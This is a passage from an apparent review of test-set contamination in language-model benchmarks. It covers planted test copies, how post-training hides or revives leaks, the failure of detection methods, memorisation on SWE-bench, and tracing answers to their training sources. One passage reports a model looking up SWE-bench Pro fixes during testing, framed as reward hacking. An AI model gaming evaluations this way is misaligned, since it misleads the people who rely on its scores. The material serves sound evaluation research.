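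The "realistic" rate also needs qualification. It comes from MBPP, whose tasks are so basic that programmers have solved them many times, whereas the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Planting four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries meant that 5% of the training examples came from a single test. On the other hand, many developers now use AI models to rewrite their training texts on a large scale, which may produce more semantic duplicates than Olmo's data contains.

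The researchers acknowledge, against their own concern, that users may not care whether a model's ability reaches beyond common tasks if developers can bring all of those tasks into the training data. This seems reasonable for everyday work such as flattening a list, but it is less reassuring for research, which aims to solve problems whose solutions aren't in the data. The researchers also warn against concluding that benchmark gains are illusory, because their results imply only that some gains are partly shallow.

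### One copy or a hundred

All of these models had finished pretraining before the experiment began. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained dozens of models, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with solutions. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens. The largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion tokens, so one copy made up 0.02% of its data and 100 copies made up 2%.

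Even one copy had a measurable effect on loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct solutions. The team fitted a curve to the losses of models of different sizes,

loss = E + C₀ × (computing power)^(−α)

where E is the loss that remains however much computing power one adds. Without contamination, E came to 3.594. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss than that, including most of those trained on a single copy. Read literally, one copy of the test was worth more than unlimited training on clean text. But the estimate of E is an extrapolation from five small sizes of model. A loss of 3.594 corresponds to a typical probability of less than 3% for each correct token, which can hardly be the best that training on web text could ever achieve.

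Despite the lower loss, models trained on up to ten copies solved about as few problems as they did without contamination. Scores jumped to near their maximum only at around 100 copies. One reason is that loss is measured one token at a time, with the model given the correct solution up to that point, whereas to answer a question the model has to produce the whole solution itself. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99% and samples from those probabilities, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

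In most of the models, the loss at position t in a solution was close to E + A × t^(−α), with different values of E, A and α for each model. The probability that a model recites a solution of T tokens is e^(−S), where S is the sum of the losses at those T positions. If E is above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length. If E is practically zero and α is above 1, S stays finite however long the solution is, so the probability levels off above zero and the model can recite even very long solutions. Heavily contaminated models reached this state.

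Recitation was fragile, though. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models. With 1,000 copies of the test in the data, it cut scores by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of an uncontaminated model. Models that had seen as many as 316 copies solved almost none of the problems when they were reworded or their numbers were changed.

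This seems to conflict with the MuSR results, where a model trained on reworded mysteries did well on the originals. The difference is probably due to the models' ability, because a model that can't follow an argument can learn little from it except the wording. Olmo 3 could already solve two thirds of the mysteries and had good worked reasoning to learn from, whereas the small models could solve hardly any competition problems.

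Larger models gained more from any given number of copies, but fresh data also reduced that gain sooner. The team extended training to as much as 16 times the original amount of text, using new web pages throughout. This lowered the test loss of clean models but could raise that of contaminated models, because the copies made up a shrinking share of the training text. The loss rose from about 32 copies upwards in 34-million-parameter models, and from a single copy in 93-million-parameter models.

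Finetuning on MATH's official practice problems lowered the loss on the test when pretraining had included fewer than ten copies of the test, and raised it when there had been more. The heavily contaminated models still learned from the practice problems, since their loss on altered problems usually fell, but forgetting the memorised solutions raised their test loss by more than this learning lowered it. A model may therefore score lower after finetuning because it has forgotten leaked answers, even if it is no worse at mathematics.

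The experiment trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, and all the models were tiny by current standards. The thresholds of 10 and 100 copies probably don't carry over to large models.

### Leaks that fade and come back

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) report in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* that leaked test problems can still matter after their effect has faded. They continued pretraining four released models, with 500 million to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. In the contaminated runs, they scattered five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test problems through the first 2 billion tokens, and more than 23 billion clean tokens followed.

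Scores rose sharply when the models were trained on the test problems, then fell back. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same, so someone who tested them only then would have concluded that the leak had no effect.

The researchers then gave both versions the same clean post-training, either supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning, and the gap reopened. The contaminated version led by more than 2 points in all but one case, and its largest lead was about 4 points.

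These differences are too small for any single gap of 2 points to be convincing. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and by the paper's own formula, the difference between two models that each score around 60% has a margin of error of about ±3.7 points, not including the random variation between training runs. The evidence is mainly that the pattern is consistent across two families of models and two subjects. The starting models may also have seen GSM8K before, which outsiders can't check because they can't inspect the original training data. That would have helped the clean versions as well, and could have made the measured gaps too small.

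The form of post-training affected what came back. After supervised finetuning, the contaminated models led only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller lead on tests that had not leaked, namely HumanEval and GSM-Plus, a set of edited GSM8K questions. To compare the two kinds of lead in mathematics, the researchers calculated

(lead on GSM8K) − (lead on GSM-Plus)

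which is large when the leak helps only with the leaked questions. It grew with model size under supervised finetuning and shrank under reinforcement learning, to below zero in some cases. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can draw more general lessons from leaked solutions, which are after all well-written worked examples.

A contaminated model can forget part of a test and still do better on it than a model that was never trained on it. This result is therefore compatible with that of Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that finetuning made heavily contaminated models forget the test. They studied models that had been trained on the test more than ten times, and compared each model with itself before and after finetuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim planted five copies and compared contaminated models with clean ones after the same finetuning.

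An obscure proof that exists as one paper and a few retellings is closer to the five-copy case than to the hundred-copy case. These experiments did not test proofs, but if the results carry over, a model might be unable to recite such a proof after pretraining and still have an advantage on its theorem after post-training.

### Leaked tests in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, get much of this ability from post-training. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted tests during post-training. In one comparison, they finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets and averaged its scores on six tests of mathematics and science.

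| Finetuning data | Average score | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% | 21.7% | 34.0% |
| 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests | 53.3% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% | 60.0% | 37.5% |

The leaked tests added almost 11 points, and a clean dataset 80 times as large as the smallest one added almost 19. A model with a higher score may have been trained on less of the test than one with a lower score. The ranking varied by test. The contaminated model came first on Minerva Math and on a set of graduate science questions, but was well behind on AIME 2025, a school competition. The clean data may still include reworded test questions, because the team checked it for shared runs of 13 words, which would miss most semantic duplicates.

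The contaminated model's 40% on AIME 2025 is surprisingly low, since its training data included every question three times with worked reasoning and it trained on that data for several passes. Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote the reasoning and found correct answers to 93% of the questions with up to 64 attempts at each, so wrong solutions can't explain much of the shortfall. A chain of reasoning thousands of tokens long may be hard to reproduce, for the same reason that long solutions were fragile in the small models.

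In its main experiments, the team leaked only half of each test. The leak raised the Qwen model's average score across the full tests from 38.4% to 47.2%. After a short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems, the clean model scored 40.5% and the contaminated model 45.6%. Leaking questions only during reinforcement learning, without worked solutions, made no clear difference, though the training may have been too short to show one.

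### Detecting the leak afterwards

Wang and colleagues also tested ten published methods for detecting contamination. Most rely on the model's confidence, because a model tends to assign higher probabilities to its answers when it has trained on the question. The team scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen leaked question above a randomly chosen unleaked one. Perfect detection scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

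Before reinforcement learning, the best method reached 89% on the Qwen model. It compares the model's confidence with that of a second model trained on similar data, which an outsider may not have. The best method without a second model uses only the average probability of the answer's tokens, and it reached 75%. After 64 steps of reinforcement learning on clean problems, the two methods fell to 80% and 61%. After 156 steps, the simpler method was close to guessing, and developers often train for thousands of steps.

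The contaminated model kept most of its higher score, so forgetting doesn't explain this. The researchers trace it to clipping, a common safeguard that stops any one answer from changing the model too much in a single update. With clipping switched off, the simpler method lost only 2 points instead of 14. They argue that clipping mostly affects unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions, so training concentrates on typical correct answers and the model's confidence on unseen questions catches up. Their mathematical argument assumes reinforcement learning on the test's own questions, which the main experiment didn't use, so the experiment without clipping is stronger evidence.

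Detection failed more completely when the leak came in the last stage of training. The team took four models that could already reason well and finetuned them only on half of each test, with worked reasoning. One model's average test score rose from 48% to 60%, and another's from 60% to 69%. No detection method averaged more than 66% on any of the four models. Some methods did somewhat better on general-knowledge questions, which need less reasoning, reaching about 76%.

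The models' confidence had risen by about the same amount on the leaked and unseen halves of the tests. With the MuSR mysteries, accuracy on both halves also rose together. When training on leaked questions improves a model on all questions of the same type, comparing its confidence on leaked and unleaked questions reveals little.

### What planting can't measure

Planting answers in the training data shows that leaked answers raise scores, and by how much under known conditions. To estimate how much a leak added to a commercial model's score, an outsider would need to know which problems leaked, how often they appeared, when in training they appeared and how much clean text followed. The experiments showed that each of these can matter, but developers rarely disclose any of them.

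OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that the company mixed material from the MATH and GSM8K training sets into GPT-4's training data. It recommends treating the GSM8K score as something between transfer to an unfamiliar test and tuning for that test. It also says OpenAI checked that the GSM8K test questions were not in the data. The disclosure is partial, because readers cannot repeat the check or find out how many reworded questions it missed.

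Even with open data, finding a leak doesn't establish its effect. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least half of ZebraLogic, an error the Olmo team has since corrected. The model's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase, but reinforcement learning can also improve a model's logic, and separating the two effects would require a second training run without the copies. For a commercial model, only the developer can do that run, so outsiders can only test the finished model.

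## Comparing familiar problems with new or altered ones

Outsiders can look for signs that a finished model was exposed to problems during training by comparing its scores on two sets of problems. One set is old enough to be in the training data, and the other is newer, freshly written or altered. They can also test whether the model still gives the right answer when it is given only part of a problem or prevented from writing out its reasoning.

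### Before and after the training cutoff

Suppose a model solves 85% of a set of older problems but only 70% of problems published after its training cutoff. Exposure to the older problems could explain the gap, but the newer ones might also be harder. To measure any difference in difficulty, researchers can test a reference model for which both sets are new, such as one that finished training before either set appeared.

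| | Older problems | Newer problems | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Reference model | 62% | 58% | 4 points |

If the newer problems cost every model 4 points, exposure accounts for the rest of model A's fall:

(85 − 70) − (62 − 58) = 11 points

This calculation assumes that the reference model saw neither set and that model A saw none of the newer problems, even reworded. Both models also need the same instructions, tools and number of attempts. The assumption that a change in difficulty affects both models equally is harder to defend. A reference model old enough to have missed both sets is usually weaker than model A, and one extra step in a problem may stop a weak model but not a strong one. The calculation also takes "equally" to mean that both scores fall by the same number of points. If the newer problems instead lower every model's odds of success by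 the same factor, exposure accounts for 12.7 points. The difference between the two methods is small here, but it can be large when a model scores near 0% or 100%.

Even if the assumptions hold, the 11 points include any advantage from training on imitations of the older problems. They could also be due to chance. If the four scores vary independently, the margin of error is about ±18 points with 100 problems in each set and about ±6 with 1,000.

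*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests soon after the organisers publish the problems. Organisers check that their problems are original, so a model tested promptly is unlikely to have seen anything very close. The team found "strong signs of contamination" in AIME 2024, a US school competition that many developers had used as a benchmark. But these contests are short, so their scores are imprecise. For a model that scores 90% on 30 problems with four attempts at each, the team's method gives a margin of about ±5 points, because it treats the attempts as 120 independent results. This margin is too narrow, because a model that solves a problem once will usually solve it again. If all four attempts always agreed, the margin would be about ±11 points.

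### Fresh copies and altered versions

Researchers can write new problems in the style of an old test instead of waiting for the next contest. In 2024 the company Scale AI created GSM1k this way, modeling it on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The same year, researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers they could change. Some models of the time did worse on the new questions than on the originals. Models have since become too good at school arithmetic for either test to reveal much.

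A multiple-choice question can be altered by changing only its options. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct one. A model that has learned to associate a question with its answer can no longer choose that answer, and has to rule out each of the other options. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93% across 16 models, and fell much less for models trained for reasoning.

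Several large models scored lower than they would have by guessing. Losing access to a remembered answer can't explain that, since a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. To do worse, a model must favour wrong answers over "None of the other answers". Part of the drop therefore comes from a bias against that option, whatever the model remembers.

The team also made the change to UNED-Access, a private set of questions that should be subject to the same bias. Scores fell more on MMLU, a widely copied public benchmark, and this difference is better evidence of exposure than the drop on MMLU alone. Comparing only the unaltered scores would have led to the opposite conclusion, because the models did slightly better on the private questions.

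Altered problems may be harder than the originals. New numbers can make the arithmetic messier, and a rewrite can introduce an ambiguity or remove a useful hint. Researchers can test for this by making the same kinds of changes to problems the model has not seen. If scores fall just as much on those, the alteration is responsible. Without this control, small drops are hard to interpret. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions and found that accuracy fell by an average of 5 points, but GPT-4o's rose by 9.

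An alteration can also be too mild to reveal exposure. Balunovic and colleagues point out that an altered problem still needs the same reasoning as the original, so a model that has memorised the method will pass. Neither a small drop in score nor a large one settles whether the model had seen the original problem.

### Completing a problem from its first part

A more direct test is to give a model the beginning of a problem and see whether it can supply the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama models. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. It then gave the correct answer, 7, which is the number of divisors of 24 greater than 1. Llama wrote a different question about divisors.

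The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly when it saw the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 correctly answered 53.6% of truncated problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after Qwen2.5, the figures were 2% and 1%. This pattern is hard to explain except by exposure to the problems in training, since skill at mathematics doesn't enable a model to guess the second half of a question. Minerva Math shows that a test can be public for years without a model memorising it.

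Completion rates depend on how much of each problem the models see. When shown the first 80%, Llama correctly completed the text of 17.8% of MATH-500 problems and 10% of AIME 2025 problems, presumably because many questions end in stock phrases. Only the part of another model's score above this baseline suggests memorisation.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a version of the test that leaves less room for guessing. The researchers gave base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other test questions with their reference answers, none of which were in its input. In one case it reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original. Over many runs it reproduced 96% of the HumanEval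 programming tasks and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated each model's score with every leaked problem marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of four models. This is a worst case for the leaks they detected, because it assumes the model could not have solved any of those problems without the leak. On GSM8K the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, but a recent model's true ability at school arithmetic is surely closer to 91%. Leaks can also go undetected. A match required the complete question and its reference answer, so the method would miss a paraphrase that a model had learned.

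### Why random rewards seemed to help

The contamination of MATH-500 also affected research on reinforcement learning, in which a correct answer normally earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with a reward that was 1 or 0 with equal probability. Such a reward carries no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had.

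The untrained Qwen model scored far lower on questions in a chat layout than on the same questions in plain text. Training with almost any reward got it used to the chat layout, so much of the apparent gain only brought it back to its plain-text score.

The researchers trace a further effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a model. Under random rewards, the pushes on a token's probability cancel out on average as long as the probability stays within 20% of its old value. Outside that range, clipping leaves only the pushes back towards it. A token with a probability of 0.5 therefore tends to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it upward. Training therefore makes likely tokens more likely, and these are the correct tokens if the model has memorised the solution.

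To test this, the team needed problems Qwen could not have seen, so they used a program to generate arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One five-step expression comes to 8586.00036544592. Models rarely get every digit of such an answer right, so the reward was a number between 0 and 1 that rose as the answer got closer. With accurate rewards, Qwen improved steadily and passed the best result it had previously reached in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model.

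The paper concludes that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength at mathematics, explains the earlier results. The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500. The conclusion about rewards is less certain, because long arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in more ways than being new. According to the paper, random rewards strengthen whatever a model is already confident about, and a model can be confident because a problem is easy for it. New competition problems on which Qwen was equally confident would have been a better control. In any case, a Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a training method teaches reasoning. The team recommends uncontaminated tests and several families of models.

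### Taking away the reasoning

A model that has memorised an answer may be able to give it without working it out. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) made models answer immediately. They began each open model's response with the words that introduce a final answer, leaving the model to fill in the answer. They told closed models to write only the answer.

Some models can do a fair amount of arithmetic without writing it down, so the team also made an altered copy of each problem with a new story and new numbers. In one original, six books make a stack 12 inches thick, at 80 pages to the inch, so each book averages 160 pages. In the altered copy, which takes the same steps to solve, five notebooks make a stack 15 inches thick, at 90 pages to the inch, so the correct answer is 270 instead of 160.

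The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The GSM8K and MATH problems came from the official training sets, which the model's developers have said they trained on. GSM1k appeared too late for them to have trained on it.

| Problems | Reasoning | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Full | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| GSM8K | None | 45.8% | 33.4% |
| MATH | None | 53.1% | 35.3% |
| GSM1k | None | 23.5% | 22.0% |

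In the GSM1k row, the same treatment made almost no difference to unseen problems, which counters the objection that the altered copies are harder, at least for this kind of alteration. The method also worked when the team reworded the GSM8K problems but kept their numbers. Accuracy without reasoning was 42%, still well above the 33.4% for altered copies.

Lan and colleagues say that reasoning masks memorisation. The first row also supports a less worrying reading, that training on the problems did not raise the model's ordinary GSM8K score. With full reasoning, the model did as well on altered problems as on the ones it had trained on.

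The team converts the p-value of each gap (the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no contamination) into a confidence score:

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), confidence = B / (B + 1)

The formula applies when p is below about 0.37. Above that, the confidence score is 0.5, which means no evidence. The scores are on the high side because B is the strongest support for contamination that the p-value could represent, and the formula assumes even odds beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 0.71.

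GPT-4o scored 0.86 on the GSM8K test questions and 0.98 on MATH-500. Without reasoning, it got 38.0% of the MATH-500 originals right and 32.9% of the altered copies. GPT-5.1 scored about 0.55 on both benchmarks. The paper suggests that OpenAI had filtered its data more thoroughly by then, which is possible. But GPT-5.1 still did 1 to 2 points better on the originals, and a gap of that size on 500 to 1,300 questions is compatible with either no exposure or a little. It is also hard to be sure that a closed model told not to reason did not do so.

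### SWE-bench and other coding tests

SWE-bench consists of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code as it was before the repair, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. AI developers often train on later versions of the same projects that already contain the repairs. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers check the tasks and published a subset of 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of programming ability.

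OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three sometimes reproduced repairs or details of the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 gave the exact repair for a login bug from a fragment of its description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

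These examples vary in strength. The description of the login bug nearly gives away the repair, so a good programmer might guess it. Nobody could guess the wording of the comment, but it was in the code until the repair deleted it. Quoting it therefore proves that the model was trained on the project, but not necessarily on the solution.

Better evidence comes from tasks that a model shouldn't be able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting was added around version 4.1 of the software.

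OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those make up 16% of the benchmark. If no one can pass them without inside knowledge, a model that hasn't memorized the answers can't score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly come from memorization.

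OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct work, and others accepted incomplete work. Models can also look up a fix during the test. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When his team at the software company Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the model's scores dropped sharply.

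None of this measures how much training exposure adds to a SWE-bench score. According to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), the original SWE-bench paper and some later ones argued that the effect was limited, partly because a task's difficulty did not depend on its date. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the contaminated tasks by looking for those whose project was probably in a model's training data and whose repair was still in the code at the cutoff. Without those tasks, the ten best systems' solve rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by over 20% in relative terms. The drop shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, which the team attributes to better generalisation. However, the remaining tasks included many whose repairs programmers had later removed or rewritten, and these may be unusual in other ways.

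Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects without changing the tasks. They reworded the bug reports, reordered and rewrote some code without changing what it did, and renamed files and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The four models they tested scored between 6 and 14.4 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the bug reports caused almost none.

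To find out whether the disguise made tasks harder in general, they applied it to 110 bugs that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, whereas its success rate on the older tasks had fallen from 46.8% to 35.6%. This is the right control, but the unchanged score is less conclusive than it looks. The model lost about a quarter of its successes on the older tasks, and the same proportional loss on the new ones would be only about 4 points, or four to five bugs, which chance could easily hide. The number of actions the model took is stronger evidence, since it rose by 76% on the older tasks and by only 8% on the new ones. If the disguise itself made the work harder, the increase should have been about the same on both.

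Chen and colleagues have good evidence that models rely on familiarity with well-known projects. But a model can be familiar with a project without remembering the repair, and human programmers also find bugs faster in code they know. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a similar result from Liang and colleagues, in which models named the correct file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for outside projects. The 53% figure suggests that much of what looks like recall is informed guessing.

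Newer coding tests have the same difficulties. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that small changes to 89 tasks lowered the score of Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a Chinese model, from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper had no altered unseen tasks for comparison, so some of the drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder. On 9 of 63 tasks in another benchmark, the same model stated requirements that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, while its predecessor did so on one. In a separate exercise, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the tests for a piece of choral music would check. It could have guessed these, since textbooks give typical ranges for choral voices. An earlier audit found that a related model, Kimi K3.1, kept applying a hidden rule after the researchers had changed the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain.

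Some developers now adjust their own scores. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened several SWE-bench tests for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. For its own new tasks, *SWE Atlas* reports that successful solutions shared little text with the original ones. This rules out copying, but a model could still have remembered the idea and written its own code.

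### Current models on fresh problems

The best models now do extremely well on problems they can't have seen, whatever effect contamination had on older scores. In 2025 this was true mainly of contests with numerical answers. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four of them, although it was released a few months after they took place. On the proofs of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the models that Balunovic and colleagues tested scored below 40%. Epoch AI sorted contest problems by difficulty and found that public models solved over 95% of those up to the middle of its scale. GPT-5 solved at least 67% of those just above the middle.

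AI models quickly got better at writing proofs. MathArena tested models on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad shortly after the contest ended in March, using three AI models as graders. The training company Enterprise DNA reported that GPT-5.4 scored 95%. A year earlier, the best models had scored close to zero. Scores on the new problems still varied widely among the leading models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 47%.

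In programming, the testing company Vals AI checks for contamination by giving models three years of problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, six problems a year. The 2026 problems came out after the models had finished training. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra solved every problem from all three years.

Memorized solutions can't explain such results, but practice on thousands of earlier contest problems could explain part of them, because contest problems are designed to be solvable with known techniques within a few hours. Once a model scores 100% on both old and new problems, comparing the two scores can no longer show whether it had seen the old ones.

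## Tracing answers back to their sources

Researchers can take a single answer and look for the training texts behind it, instead of comparing scores. They can search the training data for the same wording, estimate how much the answer depends on a given document, or try to get the model to reproduce a suspected source. If the training data is secret, they can still compare an AI-written proposal or proof with the published literature.

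### Searching for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the Allen Institute's open models. The tool compares a model's answer with all of its training data, which for Olmo 2 32B Instruct is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. A search takes about 4.5 seconds.

The tool is this fast because its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given token of the answer, the tool looks up where the text from that token onward would fall in this order. Entries that begin alike sit together, so the longest match must be one of the two neighbouring entries. The tool repeats this for every token, discards matches that lie inside longer ones, and keeps those with the rarest wording. It then displays up to ten documents for each. Matches can't run past the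 end of a sentence, so the tool finds shared phrases rather than shared arguments.

In one example, the model correctly answered a combinatorics problem from AIME 2024. OLMoTrace found one line of the model's working, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, word for word in the post-training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten. The match shows that the line was in the training data, but not that the model relied on it, because anyone who knows the formula would write the same thing. Liu and colleagues warn against treating OLMoTrace's matches as causes of the output. *DataDignity* (2026), which presents another way to rank likely sources, contains a similar warning.

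The tool can also miss a source that the model used. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks the match into shorter pieces, which occur in many other documents. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. A proof in new notation would cause the same problem, so failing to find its wording is weak evidence that the argument is new.

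### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address whether a model used a document, rather than whether the document was available. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines the influence of a training example as the extent to which giving it more or less weight changes the model's output. Deleting the document and retraining would measure this directly, but at enormous cost. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

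influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is the training document and θ is the list of the model's parameters. L(x, θ) is the model's loss on the document, and its gradient ∇L is the rate at which that loss changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around the current parameters. The product −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the parameters would shift if the document had slightly more weight. The quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer, is f. Multiplying the shift in parameters by ∇fᵀ, the gradient of f written as a row, gives the estimated change in f.

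Suppose a model had only one parameter, with ∇L = −2, H = 4 and ∇f = 3. Increasing the document's weight would shift the parameter by 2/4 = 0.5 per unit of weight, so the influence would be 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The positive sign means the document makes the answer more likely.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare recalling facts with doing mathematics. They gave 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions to each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. A typical factual question was about the height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. Ranking all the training data for even one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining,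 so the team ranked a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The sample did contain answers to some of the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the team found answers to individual steps in documents that ranked lower in influence. The top-ranked documents more often carried out the same procedure on other numbers, or stated it as a formula or a program. For the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included an explanation of how to calculate a slope for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One explanation was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line. A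 document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

This is good evidence against a simple lookup on these tasks, and it supports the view that models learn reusable procedures. The main weakness is that the documents that mattered most for reasoning may have been too rare to appear in the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the top documents were so relevant and because the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. Another weakness is that they left out the finetuning data. The tasks are also very different from research, because many web pages explain how to calculate a slope, while a rare lemma may have only one source.

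### Checking the estimates by retraining

An influence score predicts what would happen if a document were missing from the training data, and researchers can test that prediction with small models. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and computer-generated arithmetic, so they knew where all the arithmetic had come from. The arithmetic consisted of single operations and problems that multiply first and then add. The test had 200 problems in the opposite order, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying by 3 to get 156. The larger model learned to solve all 200, so it could combine familiar operations in an order absent from its training data.

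The team estimated the effect of each 512-token block of training text by following it through the actual training updates. They then removed sets of blocks, retrained the model, and compared the predicted changes in loss with the real ones. A score of 1 means the predictions ranked the changes perfectly, and 0 means they did no better than chance. The predictions scored only about 0.2 over the smaller model's whole training run, but between 0.86 and 0.99 over stretches of 100 training steps in the larger model.

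Even the accurate rankings changed when the team altered the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser. The new ranking of the same blocks was barely correlated with the old one (at most 0.09), so which individual text matters most seems to depend largely on the particular training run. Patterns by type of data did recur across runs, and the team tested each type by removing it partway through training.

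| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Calculations as program code | 139 |
| Calculations in words | 144 |

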